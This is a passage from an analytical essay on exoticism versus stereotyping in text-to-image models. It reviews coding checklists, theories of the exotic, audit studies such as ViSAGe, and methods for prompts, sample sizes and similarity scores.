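| Timelessness | Old or ceremonial objects in a present-day scene, and nothing that dates it | Arctic people in traditional clothing, hunting sea mammals, in a magazine of the 1980s |
| Sameness within the group | One dress, face or setting for people who differ, or several cultures merged into one | Gérôme's mix of Balkan, Persian or Indian, Turkish and Egyptian details in a single room |
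| Costume and colour as spectacle | Festive dress or vivid colour that draws attention away from what people are doing | A 1953 *National Geographic* layout that alternated Papuans in feathered dress with local birds |
| Missing institutions and modern work | No schools, offices, machines or traffic where the subject would lead one to expect them | A brochure that shows a capital city only through its temples |
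| People shown as objects to view | Someone on display who does nothing, or whom another figure inspects | A 1960 photograph of two women travellers smiling down at a Central African man who looks at the ground |
| Sexualised women | Nudity or a sexual pose that the activity does not call for | Gérôme's *The Slave Market*, in which a buyer examines the teeth of a naked woman |

The signs overlap, so a single feature of a picture can be counted more than once. Rose noticed this problem in Lutz and Collins's list, where "ritual focus" and "dress style" seem to overlap partly, since a coder may recognise a ritual by the local dress. The Egyptian cook in a pharaoh's headcloth would score for both timelessness and costume because of the headcloth alone. A total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many separate features of the picture produced it.

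### What two coders can agree on

Two people will usually agree on whether a picture contains a motorbike or a bare breast, but they are less likely to agree on whether it is timeless. A practical solution is to replace each sign with questions that a coder can answer by pointing at something in the picture. For timelessness, the coder can look for a phone, a wristwatch, a power line, plastic or a printed T-shirt. Coders can also count missing institutions once someone has listed which ones to expect, as Lutz and Collins did when they made the presence of Westerners a category. Rose warns that without such a list, content analysis cannot deal with what the image-maker kept out of the frame.

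Costume is hard to code correctly. Both coders can see a headwrap, but to call it festive they need to know what people in Lagos wear on an ordinary day. Two outsiders may agree with each other and both be wrong. Software can measure a picture's colour saturation precisely, but the measurement doesn't show whether the brightness comes from the subject, the style or an attempt to impress the viewer.

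Coders should measure sameness across the whole set of images, not picture by picture. They can record the headgear, skin tone and setting in each image, then count how often the same ones recur.

High agreement can also mislead. Suppose that a feature appears in 10 per cent of pictures, and that two careless coders each tick it at random 10 per cent of the time. They will agree on 82 per cent of the pictures (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both left the box empty. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

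κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For such a feature, an observed agreement of 86 per cent gives κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A study should therefore report agreement separately for each sign, especially rare ones such as nudity. The 0.22 does not estimate how well the *National Geographic* coders did, because their 86 per cent covered many categories, some much more common than others.

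Another mistake is to treat a rare feature as a common one. Lutz and Collins found that the magazine showed almost no one nude except women of colour. Wong (2017), in a student essay that draws on their book, writes instead that most of the women of colour in the magazine's photographs are nude. This does not follow from the original finding, which describes whom the editors were willing to show nude rather than what a reader usually saw. A magazine could print ten nudes in forty years, all of women of colour, and thousands of photographs of clothed women of colour.

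### Captions, buyers and viewers

The remaining signs can't be interpreted from the picture alone. A coder can record that a person looks at the camera, for example, but scholars disagree about what the look means. Some think it challenges the viewer, who can no longer watch unnoticed, while others think it amounts to consent. Lutz and Collins argue that the meaning depends on the person's expression, and that a smile usually makes the look feel like permission. Camera position is also an unreliable sign. Rose discusses a rule that close-ups make viewers feel closer to the person shown, but she points out that police mugshots are close-ups too, and newspaper readers don't feel close to the suspect.

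The sociologist Howard Becker (1998) observes that a photograph can support more than one story, and that viewers ordinarily learn from the caption which one to take from it. A *National Geographic* photograph from 1982 shows a smiling tourist in a blue dress with her arm round an unsmiling Indigenous woman in Paraguay, and an Indigenous man beside them. Without its caption, it could pass for an awkward holiday snapshot. According to the caption, which begins "Portraits for pay", the Indigenous man and woman charge 80 cents each time they pose. A reader who knows this sees a transaction, and may think better or worse of the tourist for it.

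A prompt gives some of the context for a generated image that a caption would give. A picture of a dancer in a feathered headdress is reasonable if the prompt was for a festival but odd if it was for a dentist, so coders should see the prompt before they code a generated picture for costume.

A painting can be evidence of different attitudes in its painter and its buyer. Nochlin read Gérôme's *The Snake Charmer* as a document of colonialist ideology, which is at least plausible for a French painter in the 1870s. But the painting soon went to the United States. *Reconsidering Gérôme* (2021) traces it to the collection of Alfred Corning Clark and considers how he displayed his Gérômes and how they related to American ideas of masculinity. An American collector had little stake in French colonial rule, so the painting may have meant something different to him.

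Viewers also respond to exotic images in different ways. Nochlin told an audience at the Getty, 27 years after her essay, that Gérôme's paintings had put her off "to the depths of my being", but admitted that they had also seduced her. Lutz and Collins interviewed 55 people in upstate New York and Hawaii about a set of *National Geographic* photographs. Many saw a photograph as something that a particular person had made, rather than simply looking through it at the foreigner. In *American Iconographic* (2010), Hawkins describes letters in which the magazine's early readers resisted and revised what it told them. Readers who wrote letters were not typical, but their letters show that an exotic composition can produce more than one response.

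Whether an image sexualises a woman depends on both the picture and the viewer. Nudity is easy to code, but sexual availability is harder because a photographer can suggest it with a fully dressed model, and a bare-breasted woman may just be at work. In *Consuming Orientalism*, Kim and Chung (2005) complain that most studies of women in advertising leave out race, although global marketing relies on the visual consumption of the bodies of women of colour. Coders who record nudity and pose but ignore ethnicity would miss the difference they describe. But if coders assume that difference in advance, they would find it everywhere, which is a good reason to hide the prompt's nationality while they code pose, even though they need the full prompt to code costume.

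### When the exotic is futuristic

The signs on the checklist so far place exotic people in the past, but stereotypes can also place them in the future. *Spaces of Identity* (1995), by the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins, describes how Western journalists and film-makers began to portray the Japanese during Japan's economic boom as an efficient people whose mastery of technology had made them cold and machine-like. Morley and Robins called this techno-orientalism. Later scholars use the term for images that define Asia by technology, whether as a high-tech threat or as a supply of interchangeable workers.

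The film *Blade Runner* (1982) is the usual example. Its Los Angeles of 2019 is dark, wet and crowded, with neon signs in East Asian scripts and a giant screen on which a woman made up as a geisha swallows a pill. The Asian characters are mostly in the background, selling noodles or making artificial eyes, while the main characters are nearly all white.

A coder looking for tradition would pass much of this imagery as modern, because it has no ruins and is full of machines. It still shows several of the other signs of exoticism. The crowd is uniform, the signage is a spectacle, and few of the Asian characters have a life of their own. Fabian's idea also applies to images of the future, because setting a people permanently in 2050 removes them from the viewer's present as much as setting them in 1850 does.

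The first sign therefore has to include placing people in any other time, and the fourth has to be about whether the images show ordinary modern work, because advanced technology is no substitute for it. Neon alone should not count, because parts of Tokyo do look like that at night. But a model that puts every Tokyo accountant, teacher and plumber it is asked for in a neon-lit alley in the rain has exoticised them, even if the images contain no kimonos or temples.

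## Telling exoticism apart from ordinary stereotyping

If a model puts every Tokyo accountant in a neon-lit alley, its images stereotype Japanese office workers, and anyone can show this by counting how many images use that setting. To show that the images also exoticise these workers, critics need to identify something beyond the stereotype. Otherwise "exoticism" is just another word for stereotyping, and critics could use existing stereotype tests instead.

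### Exotic to whom?

*French Theory and the Exotic*, a chapter from 2009, traces the French adjective *exotique* to the sixteenth century, when it meant only that a natural or cultural product came from another country. In principle, French wine would have been exotic in China. But Europeans soon used the word only for things foreign to them, and by 1845, when the noun *exotisme* appeared, it suggested hackneyed imagery and a false picture of other peoples.

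The poet and archaeologist Victor Segalen tried to redefine exoticism in notes he made between 1904 and 1918, published in English as *Essay on Exoticism* (2002). In the opening pages, he rejects the palm tree, the camel, the pith helmet and the programmes of the Cook travel agency. He wanted to keep the perception that something is other than oneself, which he called "the ability to conceive otherwise". He thought the past could be exotic as well as distant places, so on his view a pharaoh's headcloth is exotic to everyone alive today, including Egyptians.

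Segalen's ideal traveller feels how different other people are, does not try to assimilate them, and notices that they find him odd too. Forsdick (2021), in *Concepts voyageurs*, admires this but points out that Segalen disliked mixing between peoples. Segalen set his books in Tahiti before colonisation and China before the revolution. In an unfinished work, his hero, based on the painter Gauguin, rejects a woman of mixed descent as worse than the offspring of a snake and a bird. Forsdick finds no sign that Segalen wanted to defend a racial hierarchy. But anyone who values other peoples for their difference has a reason to want them to stay different, and so to be disappointed by an Egyptian in a grey suit.

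*The Postcolonial Exotic* (Huggan, 2001), a study of how publishers market writers from former colonies, defines exoticism as "a particular mode of aesthetic perception" rather than a quality of people, objects or places. This way of seeing makes things strange even as it domesticates them. The thing must be familiar enough for the viewer to enjoy and strange enough to hold their interest. One of Huggan's examples is a Turkmen saddlebag. Its owner in Turkmenistan would see it as luggage, but it became exotic when someone took it off the horse and displayed it in a Western home. The headcloth has similarly been moved from the tomb to the kitchen.

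Huggan also argues that such enjoyment hides unequal power, because the spectacle draws attention away from it. Yet he accepts that exoticism has served reconciliation as well as conquest, so exoticism does not by itself establish whose interests it serves.

In *Against Exoticism*, the anthropologists Kapferer and Theodossopoulos argue from the Greek *éxo*, "outside", that anything can be exotic to anything else. They want to keep the exotic, meaning whatever lies outside an observer's experience and might change the observer's mind. They reject exoticism, which they define as misreading a difference, for instance by forcing it into unsuitable categories. They mention Horace Miner's 1956 study of the "Nacirema" ("American" spelled backwards), which makes American bathroom habits and even a medicine cabinet seem exotic just by describing them from an outsider's point of view.

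Forsdick recalls two writers from Martinique who asked what happens when only one side's point of view counts. In 1959 René Ménil called mutual exoticism normal, because two peoples look strange to each other when they meet. Colonial rule destroyed this balance by distorting even how colonised people saw themselves. Frantz Fanon had argued in 1956 that exoticism is a kind of simplification, in which one culture appears dynamic and deep while the other appears as a set of curiosities and things, "never a structure".

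These writers disagree about whether exoticism can ever be a virtue. They all assume an outsider, though, someone to whom the thing is strange.

### What makes a stereotype

Stereotyping doesn't require an outsider, since Finns can stereotype Finns. Whether a generalisation is a stereotype depends on how it relates to the people it covers, and philosophers disagree about whether a stereotype has to be false.

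In *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), Lawrence Blum defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold in a way that makes them largely immune to contrary evidence. Someone with a stereotype sees the expected trait in people who lack it and overlooks the opposite trait in people who have it. Blum objects even to flattering stereotypes, such as the assumption that a Black stranger is good at sport, because the person making the assumption fails to see the stranger as an individual.

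Erin Beeghly's *What is a Stereotype? What is Stereotyping?* (2015) defends a more neutral view. To stereotype people is to judge them by their group membership, and the judgement may be accurate and harmless. On this view, a Londoner who expects a visitor from Helsinki to own a winter coat is stereotyping her, and is very probably right. Beeghly defends this view because she thinks the claim that stereotyping is wrong should need an argument, rather than being true by definition.

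Her view is more practical for judging images because a coder can establish that a generalisation is present and decide later whether it is true or harmful. But Blum's account will matter below because it treats resistance to contrary evidence as part of what an ordinary stereotype is.

*The Other Question*, a 1983 essay by the literary theorist Homi Bhabha, examines the colonial stereotype. Bhabha noticed that colonial writers portrayed the African as both a savage and the most obedient of servants, and as both sexually rampant and as innocent as a child, attaching contempt and desire to the same figure. He also noticed that colonisers kept repeating what everyone supposedly already knew, which he explained psychoanalytically in terms of anxiety. His description may fit generated images, but anxiety cannot explain them, since a diffusion model has none and repeats a detail such as a headcloth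 because it is probable.

### A definition without a viewer

The definition that Ghosh and colleagues gave in 2024 turns on over-representing some features of a culture, often at the expense of accuracy. "Over-representing" implies a comparison with real life, which could be written as a ratio:

over-representation = share of images with the feature / base rate of the feature

Suppose 90 per cent of a model's pictures of Indian women show a saree, and 45 per cent of Indian women wear one on an ordinary day. The ratio of these two figures is 2, even if the model draws every saree perfectly. Because the definition includes the word "often", a set of pictures can be exotic without any single picture being inaccurate.

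As with the Swiss chalets, the definition is too broad because it doesn't require a viewer, strangeness or a difference in power. It covers a Finland made of snow and even the Frenchman in a beret, a very ordinary stereotype. Ghosh and colleagues clearly had a viewer in mind, since they connect their findings to Said and describe a Western gaze on India. But they left this out of the definition, so someone who applies it as written will find exoticism wherever a model exaggerates.

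For stereotyping they kept the definition from Dev and colleagues, which concerns overgeneralised beliefs about a person's attributes. In theory this separates the two harms, because exoticism concerns features of a culture and stereotyping concerns individuals. The distinction works for a picture of an Indian market with splashes of neon green, which involves no individual's attributes, but not for a picture of a woman in a saree. The saree is both a feature of the culture and an attribute the model has assigned to her because she is Indian. Their own summary of the evidence also mixes the two harms, describing outputs that "persistently overrepresent specific stereotypes associated with India".

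### Whether persistence marks the difference

In their 2025 audit, Ghosh and colleagues argue that exoticism is more than visual stereotyping by nationality, because the stereotype persists whatever else the prompt contains. The images showed Egyptians in ancient Egyptian costume even in the kitchen and on an aeroplane, and Mexicans in sombreros even while hiking and playing football.

A prompt for a person cooking contains two cues about dress, the nationality and the activity. In the study, the model dressed the British cook according to the activity and the Egyptian cook according to the nationality. Few Britons wear a chef's hat at home, so the model had stereotyped the British cook's job. The difference closely resembles Fanon's complaint, since one people is shown doing things while the other is always on display.

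But a strong stereotype would produce the same result. If a model associates "Egyptian" with the headcloth more strongly than it associates "cooking" with an apron, the headcloth will remain when the activity changes. Blum's account of stereotypes in general already included this resistance. The 2025 paper also mentions earlier work in which generators heavily featured wheelchairs in pictures of disabled people. If the wheelchair remained whether the person was cooking or at the office, that would be a persistent stereotype, but not exoticism.

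Some persistent features aren't stereotypes in the usual sense. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for people from Nagaland, Meghalaya and Assam in north-east India, the generators kept adding red clothing, and the researchers don't know why. It may reflect traditional dress or a quirk of the models. A persistent feature can also be accurate, such as a turban on an observant Sikh man whether he is cooking, driving or teaching. The white robes that the models gave Sudanese people are an intermediate case, because they are common in Sudan but are not the only clothes people wear there.

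Exoticism does not require persistence under re-prompting either. Critics learned to recognise exoticism from brochures and paintings such as *The Snake Charmer*, which cannot be re-prompted. If persistence were necessary, these works would not count as exoticist.

### What ViSAGe had already found

In January 2024, *ViSAGe*, by Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, reported a "stereotypical pull" in an early version of Stable Diffusion, a tendency to return to the stereotype when the prompt is neutral or asks for something else. Ghosh and colleagues were therefore only partly right when they wrote in 2025 that earlier research had not explored such persistence at scale through varied prompts.

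The researchers began with an existing collection of written stereotypes about nationalities. Three annotators judged whether each of its 1,994 attributes could be shown in a picture, and the researchers kept the 385 on which all three said yes. For each of 135 nationalities, they generated three sets of images. The first used a neutral prompt such as "a Bangladeshi person", the second added a stereotypical attribute such as "poor", and the third added a non-stereotypical one such as "rich". Software converted each picture into a list of numbers and compared the sets by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

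| Nationality | Neutral and stereotypical | Neutral and non-stereotypical | Stereotypical and non-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladeshi | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Mexican | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Swiss | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Canadian | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the neutral pictures were closer to the stereotypical set than to the other set. Jha and colleagues emphasise this result, but it concerns the default depiction. The last column shows persistence, because a high score there means that asking for something else hardly changed the picture.

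A strong default to a stereotype is not always a persistent one. Canada has a strong default, with neutral pictures much closer to the stereotype, but a different prompt changes the images considerably. Bangladesh's neutral pictures lean towards its stereotype by only 0.03, because all three sets of images look nearly alike. This supports treating persistence as separate from the strength of a default.

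The uniformity of the pictures still doesn't seem to come from exoticism. The ten nationalities with the most uniform pictures include South Sudanese, Nigeriens, North Koreans, Djiboutians and Malawians. Bhutan and Mongolia, which brochures do exoticise, are also on the list, but Egypt, India, Japan and Mexico, which painters and travel writers have exoticised for much longer, rank lower. Mexicans score 0.86 in the last column, the same as Lithuanians and slightly above Poles at 0.855. Finns come last in the overall ranking. One possible explanation is that the model was trained on few pictures of people from South Sudan or Niger and had little variety to draw on. Jha and colleagues did not test this, but if it is right, persistence partly measures how little the model has learned about a country.

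Comparisons between countries are also rough, because the collection had only one visual stereotype each for the Swiss and Canadians but 63 for Australians. The scores compare whole pictures, so they don't show which feature stayed.

When Jha and colleagues changed the adjectives in their prompts, pictures of Mexicans varied about as much as pictures of Poles. The 2025 audit by Ghosh and colleagues changed the activities instead, and the sombrero kept appearing in pictures of Mexicans. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the contrast is a good reason to check which prompt changes a feature persisted through before treating persistence as a single property of a model.

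### Five pictures

Attraction and distance could also separate exoticism from stereotyping. Exotic pictures tend to flatter or fascinate, while stereotypes often insult. Distance here means distance from an assumed viewer, the person who would find the picture's unremarkable details normal.

A generator's defaults suggest which viewer to assume when judging its images. Western-looking churches were the Google models' default for "a house of worship". Ghosh and colleagues chose the United States, Britain and Australia for comparison partly because earlier research had found that the default "person" most resembled people from those countries. The assumed viewer in the table is therefore American or British.

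| Picture | Attractive? | Persistent? | Foreign to the assumed viewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Muslim man as a terrorist | No | Unclear without varied prompts | Only if dress or setting makes him so |
| An American in a baseball cap | Neither way | Unclear, because the prompt asked for a cap | No |
| An Egyptian in a pharaoh's headcloth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A snowbound Finland | Yes | Yes, when prompt revision adds snow to unrelated scenes | Mildly |
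| A slum street | Usually not | Often, since signs of poverty survived a prompt for a rich district | Depends on how the picture presents it |

Attraction distinguishes exoticism from other stereotyping in the obvious cases. The terrorist is a hostile stereotype and the pharaoh is a glamorous one, and most people would call only the pharaoh "exotic". Huggan quotes the critic Tzvetan Todorov, who called exoticism "praise without knowledge", and the pharaoh's headcloth fits that description well.

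Treating praise as exoticism and contempt as ordinary stereotyping fails in less obvious cases. The collection that Jha and colleagues used lists the French as elegant, which is praise but would hardly seem exotic to a Londoner. Negative portrayals can also be exoticising. Kapferer and Theodossopoulos describe foreigners in Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami who portrayed local people as helpless victims or as unreliable and uncivilised, and they count both portrayals as exoticising. If Bhabha is right that contempt and desire tend to be present in the same figure, it will often be impossible to sort pictures by which of the two they express.

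Distance from the assumed viewer is a better way to tell the two apart. The baseball cap and the headcloth both stand for a nationality, but only the headcloth makes its wearer seem foreign to that viewer. To a viewer in Cairo, the cap might make an American seem foreign. One would expect this reversal from the accounts of Huggan and of Kapferer and Theodossopoulos.

The terrorist looks like a counterexample because the picture certainly distances the man from the viewer, so it helps to judge its features one at a time. Showing him as violent stereotypes how Muslims behave, whether he wears a robe or a tracksuit. If the picture also includes a desert cave and a curved dagger, those details are exotic. The judgment can also depend on the viewer. One generator gave a Muslim surgeon in India a skullcap and a Hindu surgeon a scrub cap. The skullcap is a stereotype to an Indian viewer who sees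 skullcaps every week, but it may be exotic to a viewer in Ohio.

Finland counts as mildly exotic under this test, which is a reasonable result. Its snow can be a spectacle to someone from Texas, though a Swede would find it a familiar nuisance. Said's larger charge doesn't apply to the Finns or the Swiss, but people can look exotic to outsiders without being under anyone's power.

The boundary between exoticism and ordinary stereotyping is a matter of degree, because every national stereotype depends on distance. People notice whatever sets a group apart, and the beret became the Frenchman's emblem because Englishmen didn't wear one. A beret makes a Frenchman slightly foreign to an English viewer, who can easily imagine him taking it off and going to work. A pharaoh's headcloth leaves the viewer with almost nothing in common with the Egyptian.

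### Where poverty belongs

Researchers disagree about whether images of poverty count as exoticism. In their 2023 study of South Asia, Qadri and colleagues list poverty and exoticism as separate tropes. Ghosh and colleagues treat rural poverty in pictures of India as part of exoticism, mainly because it persisted across prompts. Their participants could accept village women as the default, since almost 65 per cent of Indians lived in rural areas at the last count. But they objected when the prompt "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced much the same women, because that district has some of the world's most expensive property.

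Qadri and colleagues' arrangement is better. Showing Indians as poor whatever the prompt is a serious fault, but persistence alone doesn't make the pictures exotic, for the reasons given above. *ViSAGe* shows that much of this fault can be described without the word "exotic". About half of the study's pictures of Bangladeshis contained signs of poverty, and "poor" was already on the list of stereotypes about them.

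The broader sense of "exoticism" fits poorly in the 2025 audit, which extends the term to caste. A generated picture of a Brahmin student, from the most privileged caste, shows a chest of drawers and a plant, while a Dalit student, from the group that caste society treated as untouchable, sits at a low table in a dull room. The audit calls this exoticising the Dalit as impoverished, but the room is not strange or picturesque, and an Indian viewer would find it familiar. The complaint is that the model reproduces a belief about who is poor and who deserves to be. "Stereotyping" and "disparagement" already cover that, and "exoticism" makes it sound milder than it is.

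A picture can make poverty exotic by presenting it as a spectacle. Tour companies sell walks through slums in Mumbai and Rio de Janeiro, and photographers have long liked to shoot bright laundry against crumbling walls. An AI-generated image of a slum in golden evening light, with barefoot children smiling at the camera, would be both stereotyped and exoticized. An image of the same street under a grey sky, with people queuing for a bus, would at most be stereotyped.

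### Two questions about one feature

Stereotyping depends on whether an image gives people a feature with little regard for how they differ from one another, while exoticism depends on whether that feature makes them seem strange or picturesque to an outside viewer. Attraction and persistence are useful evidence, but neither is enough to determine whether an image is exoticizing.

Exoticism and stereotyping overlap heavily in generated images. A single painting such as *The Snake Charmer* can be exotic, but auditors judge image generators on many pictures, and an exotic feature that recurs on person after person becomes a generalisation about them. The headcloth and the sombrero are therefore both exotic and stereotypical. The attributes that annotators rated for *ViSAGe* included "sombrero" and "snake charmer", so a good stereotype test will catch much of what critics of exoticism complain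 about. It won't identify which stereotypes are exotic, because that requires deciding who the viewer is.

That decision can change how we judge a model. One model might show Egyptians as pharaohs, belly dancers, desert nomads and Ottoman pashas in turn. Its pictures vary a great deal, yet every one of them presents Egyptians as a spectacle for outsiders. A second model might put every Egyptian in the same blue shirt and jeans, whatever the activity. It reduces tens of millions of adults to one outfit and would score far worse than the first on a measure of similarity, but its pictures aren't exotic.

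## Testing a model: prompts, comparison groups and scores

To test whether a model exoticises Egyptians, auditors must choose prompts, a comparison group, the number of images and a scoring method, and each choice can change the result.

### Change the activity, keep the nationality

Comparing two prompts is most informative when they differ in only one respect. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues used this principle to separate the effect of a prompt's language from that of naming a nation. They compared "a photo of Russian food" with "a photo of food" translated into Russian, and with "a photo of food" in English followed by nonsense in Cyrillic script.

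Auditors test for persistence by keeping the nationality fixed and changing the activity. In their 2025 audit, Ghosh and colleagues filled in the template "A person from [country] [activity]" for 16 countries and ten activities, including hiking, flying, cooking, playing golf, buying groceries and going clubbing. If the person wears a headcloth when cooking, playing golf and flying, the nationality is the most likely reason, since it is the only detail the prompts share.

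The choice of activities matters too. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked DALL-E 3 and Google's Nano Banana Pro for pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing five activities, and recorded whether anyone wore traditional dress. Traditional dress appeared in 45 per cent of the cooking pictures but only 12 per cent of the pictures of a person working from home on a laptop. An audit using only the cooking prompt would have reported nearly four times the rate of one using only the laptop prompt. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the laptop prompt was for one person and the cooking prompt was for a couple.

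Auditors can also ask for different clothes outright instead of hinting at them with a new activity. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,831 sets of three prompts. As in *ViSAGe*, one prompt is neutral, one asks for the stereotype and one asks for something else, but here all three describe the same scene. For "a mover helping with relocation", the Chinese model Qwen-Image drew a man, and when the researchers asked for a woman mover, it still drew a man in every picture they sampled. In scenes where all three of its neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the model followed 97 per cent of requests for the stereotype and 54 per cent of requests for the opposite. The same design would suit exoticism, with prompts for an Egyptian cooking, an Egyptian cooking in a pharaoh's headcloth, and an Egyptian cooking in a baseball cap.

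The language of the prompt can change the result even if the prompt never names a country. *SoS* (2026) reports that Finnish prompts tended to produce snowy forests, with trees in more than 68 per cent of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures. The image format also matters. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), the bias score of Google's Nano Banana 2 was 27.5 percentage points higher for comics than for photographs when the prompts were in English. Most audits of exoticism use English prompts and ask for photograph-like images, so they may miss much of what users get when they write in other languages or ask for other formats, such as comics.

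### Compared with whom?

A score for Egypt means little without a score for another country to compare it with. Ghosh and colleagues chose the United States, Britain and Australia for comparison, which makes a large gap likely. All three are Western, but they are also rich, English-speaking and probably well represented in the training data, and any of these traits could be the reason if Mexicans come out worse than Americans. An auditor could separate these explanations by adding a Western country that is not English-speaking, such as France, a small Western country with fewer pictures online, such as Latvia, and a non-Western country that people photograph constantly, such as Japan. The earlier finding that images of Mexicans were no more uniform than images of Lithuanians shows how much the result can depend on the comparison country.

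Alsudais avoided the problem by testing nearly every country and grouping them afterwards by World Bank region and income. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4 per cent of all pictures, 70.4 per cent of those showing people from the Middle East and North Africa, and 65.0 per cent of those showing people from South Asia. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, its link with region (0.43) was stronger than its link with national income (0.28). Poverty alone therefore doesn't explain which people are shown in traditional dress.

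The comparison group can also come from the same country. Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians, and the model then added stereotypical headgear, ornaments and dress, whatever the person was doing. Americans at work sat at desks, while Indigenous people at work handled sticks in rural settings. Americans in parliament sat in an official chamber, while Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire. When the prompt asked for people wearing caps, the model gave Americans baseball caps and Indigenous Americans feathers.

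For a portrait of "an Indigenous American" with nothing else specified, one can reasonably defend the model by saying that the user wants to see that the person is Indigenous, and that a picture can show this only through some visible marker. This defense doesn't explain the fire in parliament or excuse ignoring the cap.

Within India, the same team compared Brahmins with Dalits. The Brahmin professor sat in what looked like a classroom, while the Dalit professor taught outdoors with students on the ground. In the temple images, the Brahmin stood inside and the Dalit stood outside, which matches a real and unjust practice of keeping Dalits out. The comparison is a good one whether or not "exoticism" is the right word for the contrast. Both prompts name the same country, so a difference between Indian and American pictures can't explain it.

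### How many images?

Each image is a fresh draw from the model's distribution, so an auditor is estimating how often a feature appears. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) sets this out formally. A human or software judge marks whether each image shows the feature, and the number of images that show it follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

Suppose the true rate is p. If the images are independent, the chance that all n of them show the feature is pⁿ. The usual 95 per cent standard accepts any rate that would produce such a run at least one time in twenty, so the lowest acceptable rate is

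p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Images that all show the feature | Lowest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 25 of 25 | 89% |

A model that draws Egyptians in headcloths less than half the time could still produce four out of four, so that result is weak evidence of a stereotype. Twenty-five out of 25 is much stronger evidence. Even if none of 25 images shows a headcloth, the true rate could be as high as 11 per cent.

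The 2025 audit reports the number of images per prompt inconsistently, which affects the bound. Its main text describes 25 images per prompt, but an appendix lists 480 prompts, each run twice, for a total of 960 images. With two images per prompt, the bound is 22 per cent rather than 89, although pooling images across a country's activities would help.

Another weakness of the caste and Indigenous comparisons is the lack of counts. Ghosh and colleagues generated 25 Stable Diffusion images for each but present them through selected pictures, so a reader can't tell whether the Dalit professor taught outdoors in all 25 images or in five.

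Selecting striking cases after seeing the images also exaggerates the pattern. Dai and colleagues showed this with their own benchmark, for which they had kept only prompts whose neutral images leaned towards the stereotype, judging from three images per prompt. When they generated new images for 300 of these prompts, only 61 per cent still leaned that way, compared with 9 per cent for 300 prompts they had rejected. The pattern was real, but the selection had exaggerated it. An auditor who notices sombreros in one batch of images should therefore count how often they appear in a new batch.

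### What a similarity score measures

Counting headcloths requires someone to decide in advance to look for headcloths. Ghosh and colleagues instead scored whole pictures by cosine similarity, as *ViSAGe* had done. CLIP, Stable Diffusion's text encoder, can also turn pictures into lists of numbers, and pictures with similar contents tend to get similar lists. For two such lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

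The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths as vectors. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / 25, or 0.96. CLIP's lists have hundreds of entries, and none of them simply stands for "hat".

The auditors generated baseline pictures from prompts such as "person from Egypt". They then scored how similar the pictures of Egyptians cooking, hiking and so on were to this baseline, and averaged the scores. A high average means that the activity changed the picture very little.

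The thirteen Global South countries averaged 0.74 and the three Global North countries 0.40. Papua New Guinea scored highest, at 0.88, because the model repeatedly generated shirtless people with face paint and ornaments, even on a flight. The United States scored lowest, at 0.36. Every Global South country scored above every Global North country, but scores for single activities overlapped. For example, Colombians on a flight scored 0.46, lower than Australians cooking, at 0.52.

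The gap is large, and manual inspection of the pictures supports it. The auditors attribute it mainly to clothing, but the evidence for this is weaker. To explain the score, they show a pair of pictures with different attire and backgrounds, which scores 0.37, and a pair that differs only in background, which scores 0.91. They don't show a pair with the same background and different clothes, which would isolate the effect of clothing.

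The scores for being at home suggest that the setting may affect the results. Being at home calls for no special clothes, so pictures of it should stay close to the baseline for every nationality. They did for Libyans (0.91), Hondurans (0.88) and Mexicans (0.87), but Americans at home scored 0.29, their lowest score for any activity. Perhaps the default picture of a Mexican already had a house in the background and the default picture of an American did not. The score would then be comparing settings, and clothes such as a sombrero might have little effect on it.

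The test also lacks a baseline for how much pictures from the same prompt vary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pairs of pictures from the prompt "person from the USA" have an average similarity of 0.40, and pairs from "person from Egypt" 0.95. An American average of 0.36 would mean that adding activities changed the pictures little beyond the usual variation, while the actual Egyptian average of 0.73 would mean that activities changed them a lot. This would reverse the conclusion about which nationality's pictures change less with the activity. Auditors can easily check this by comparing the baseline pictures with one another and subtracting each nationality's average from its baseline.

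### Scarce data

Scarce training data may have raised some of these scores, and it is also a possible reason for the uniform pictures in *ViSAGe*. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found African countries substantially underrepresented in large collections of captioned images. It treats the variety of a country's pictures separately from their number, which is sensible, since many photographs of the same waterfall would teach a model little about the people living near it.

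*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three models drew the buildings, clothes and food of ten countries. For each country, three local people compared generated pictures with real photographs and rated the similarity from 1 to 5. South Korea, Mexico, Britain and the United States mostly ranked in the top half. Ethiopia and Azerbaijan, which the researchers class as underrepresented because their main languages have few digital resources, mostly ranked in the bottom half.

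The amount of training data does not easily explain the exceptions. Stable Diffusion XL, the model in the exoticism audit, did worst on China in all three categories, although the researchers count China as overrepresented. Stable Diffusion 3 did best of all on Azerbaijani architecture. Different people also judged each country's images, so three strict judges in China could have lowered its ranking even if the images were no worse. Scarce data probably explains some of the poor results for Ethiopia, but nobody can tell how much from a similarity score.

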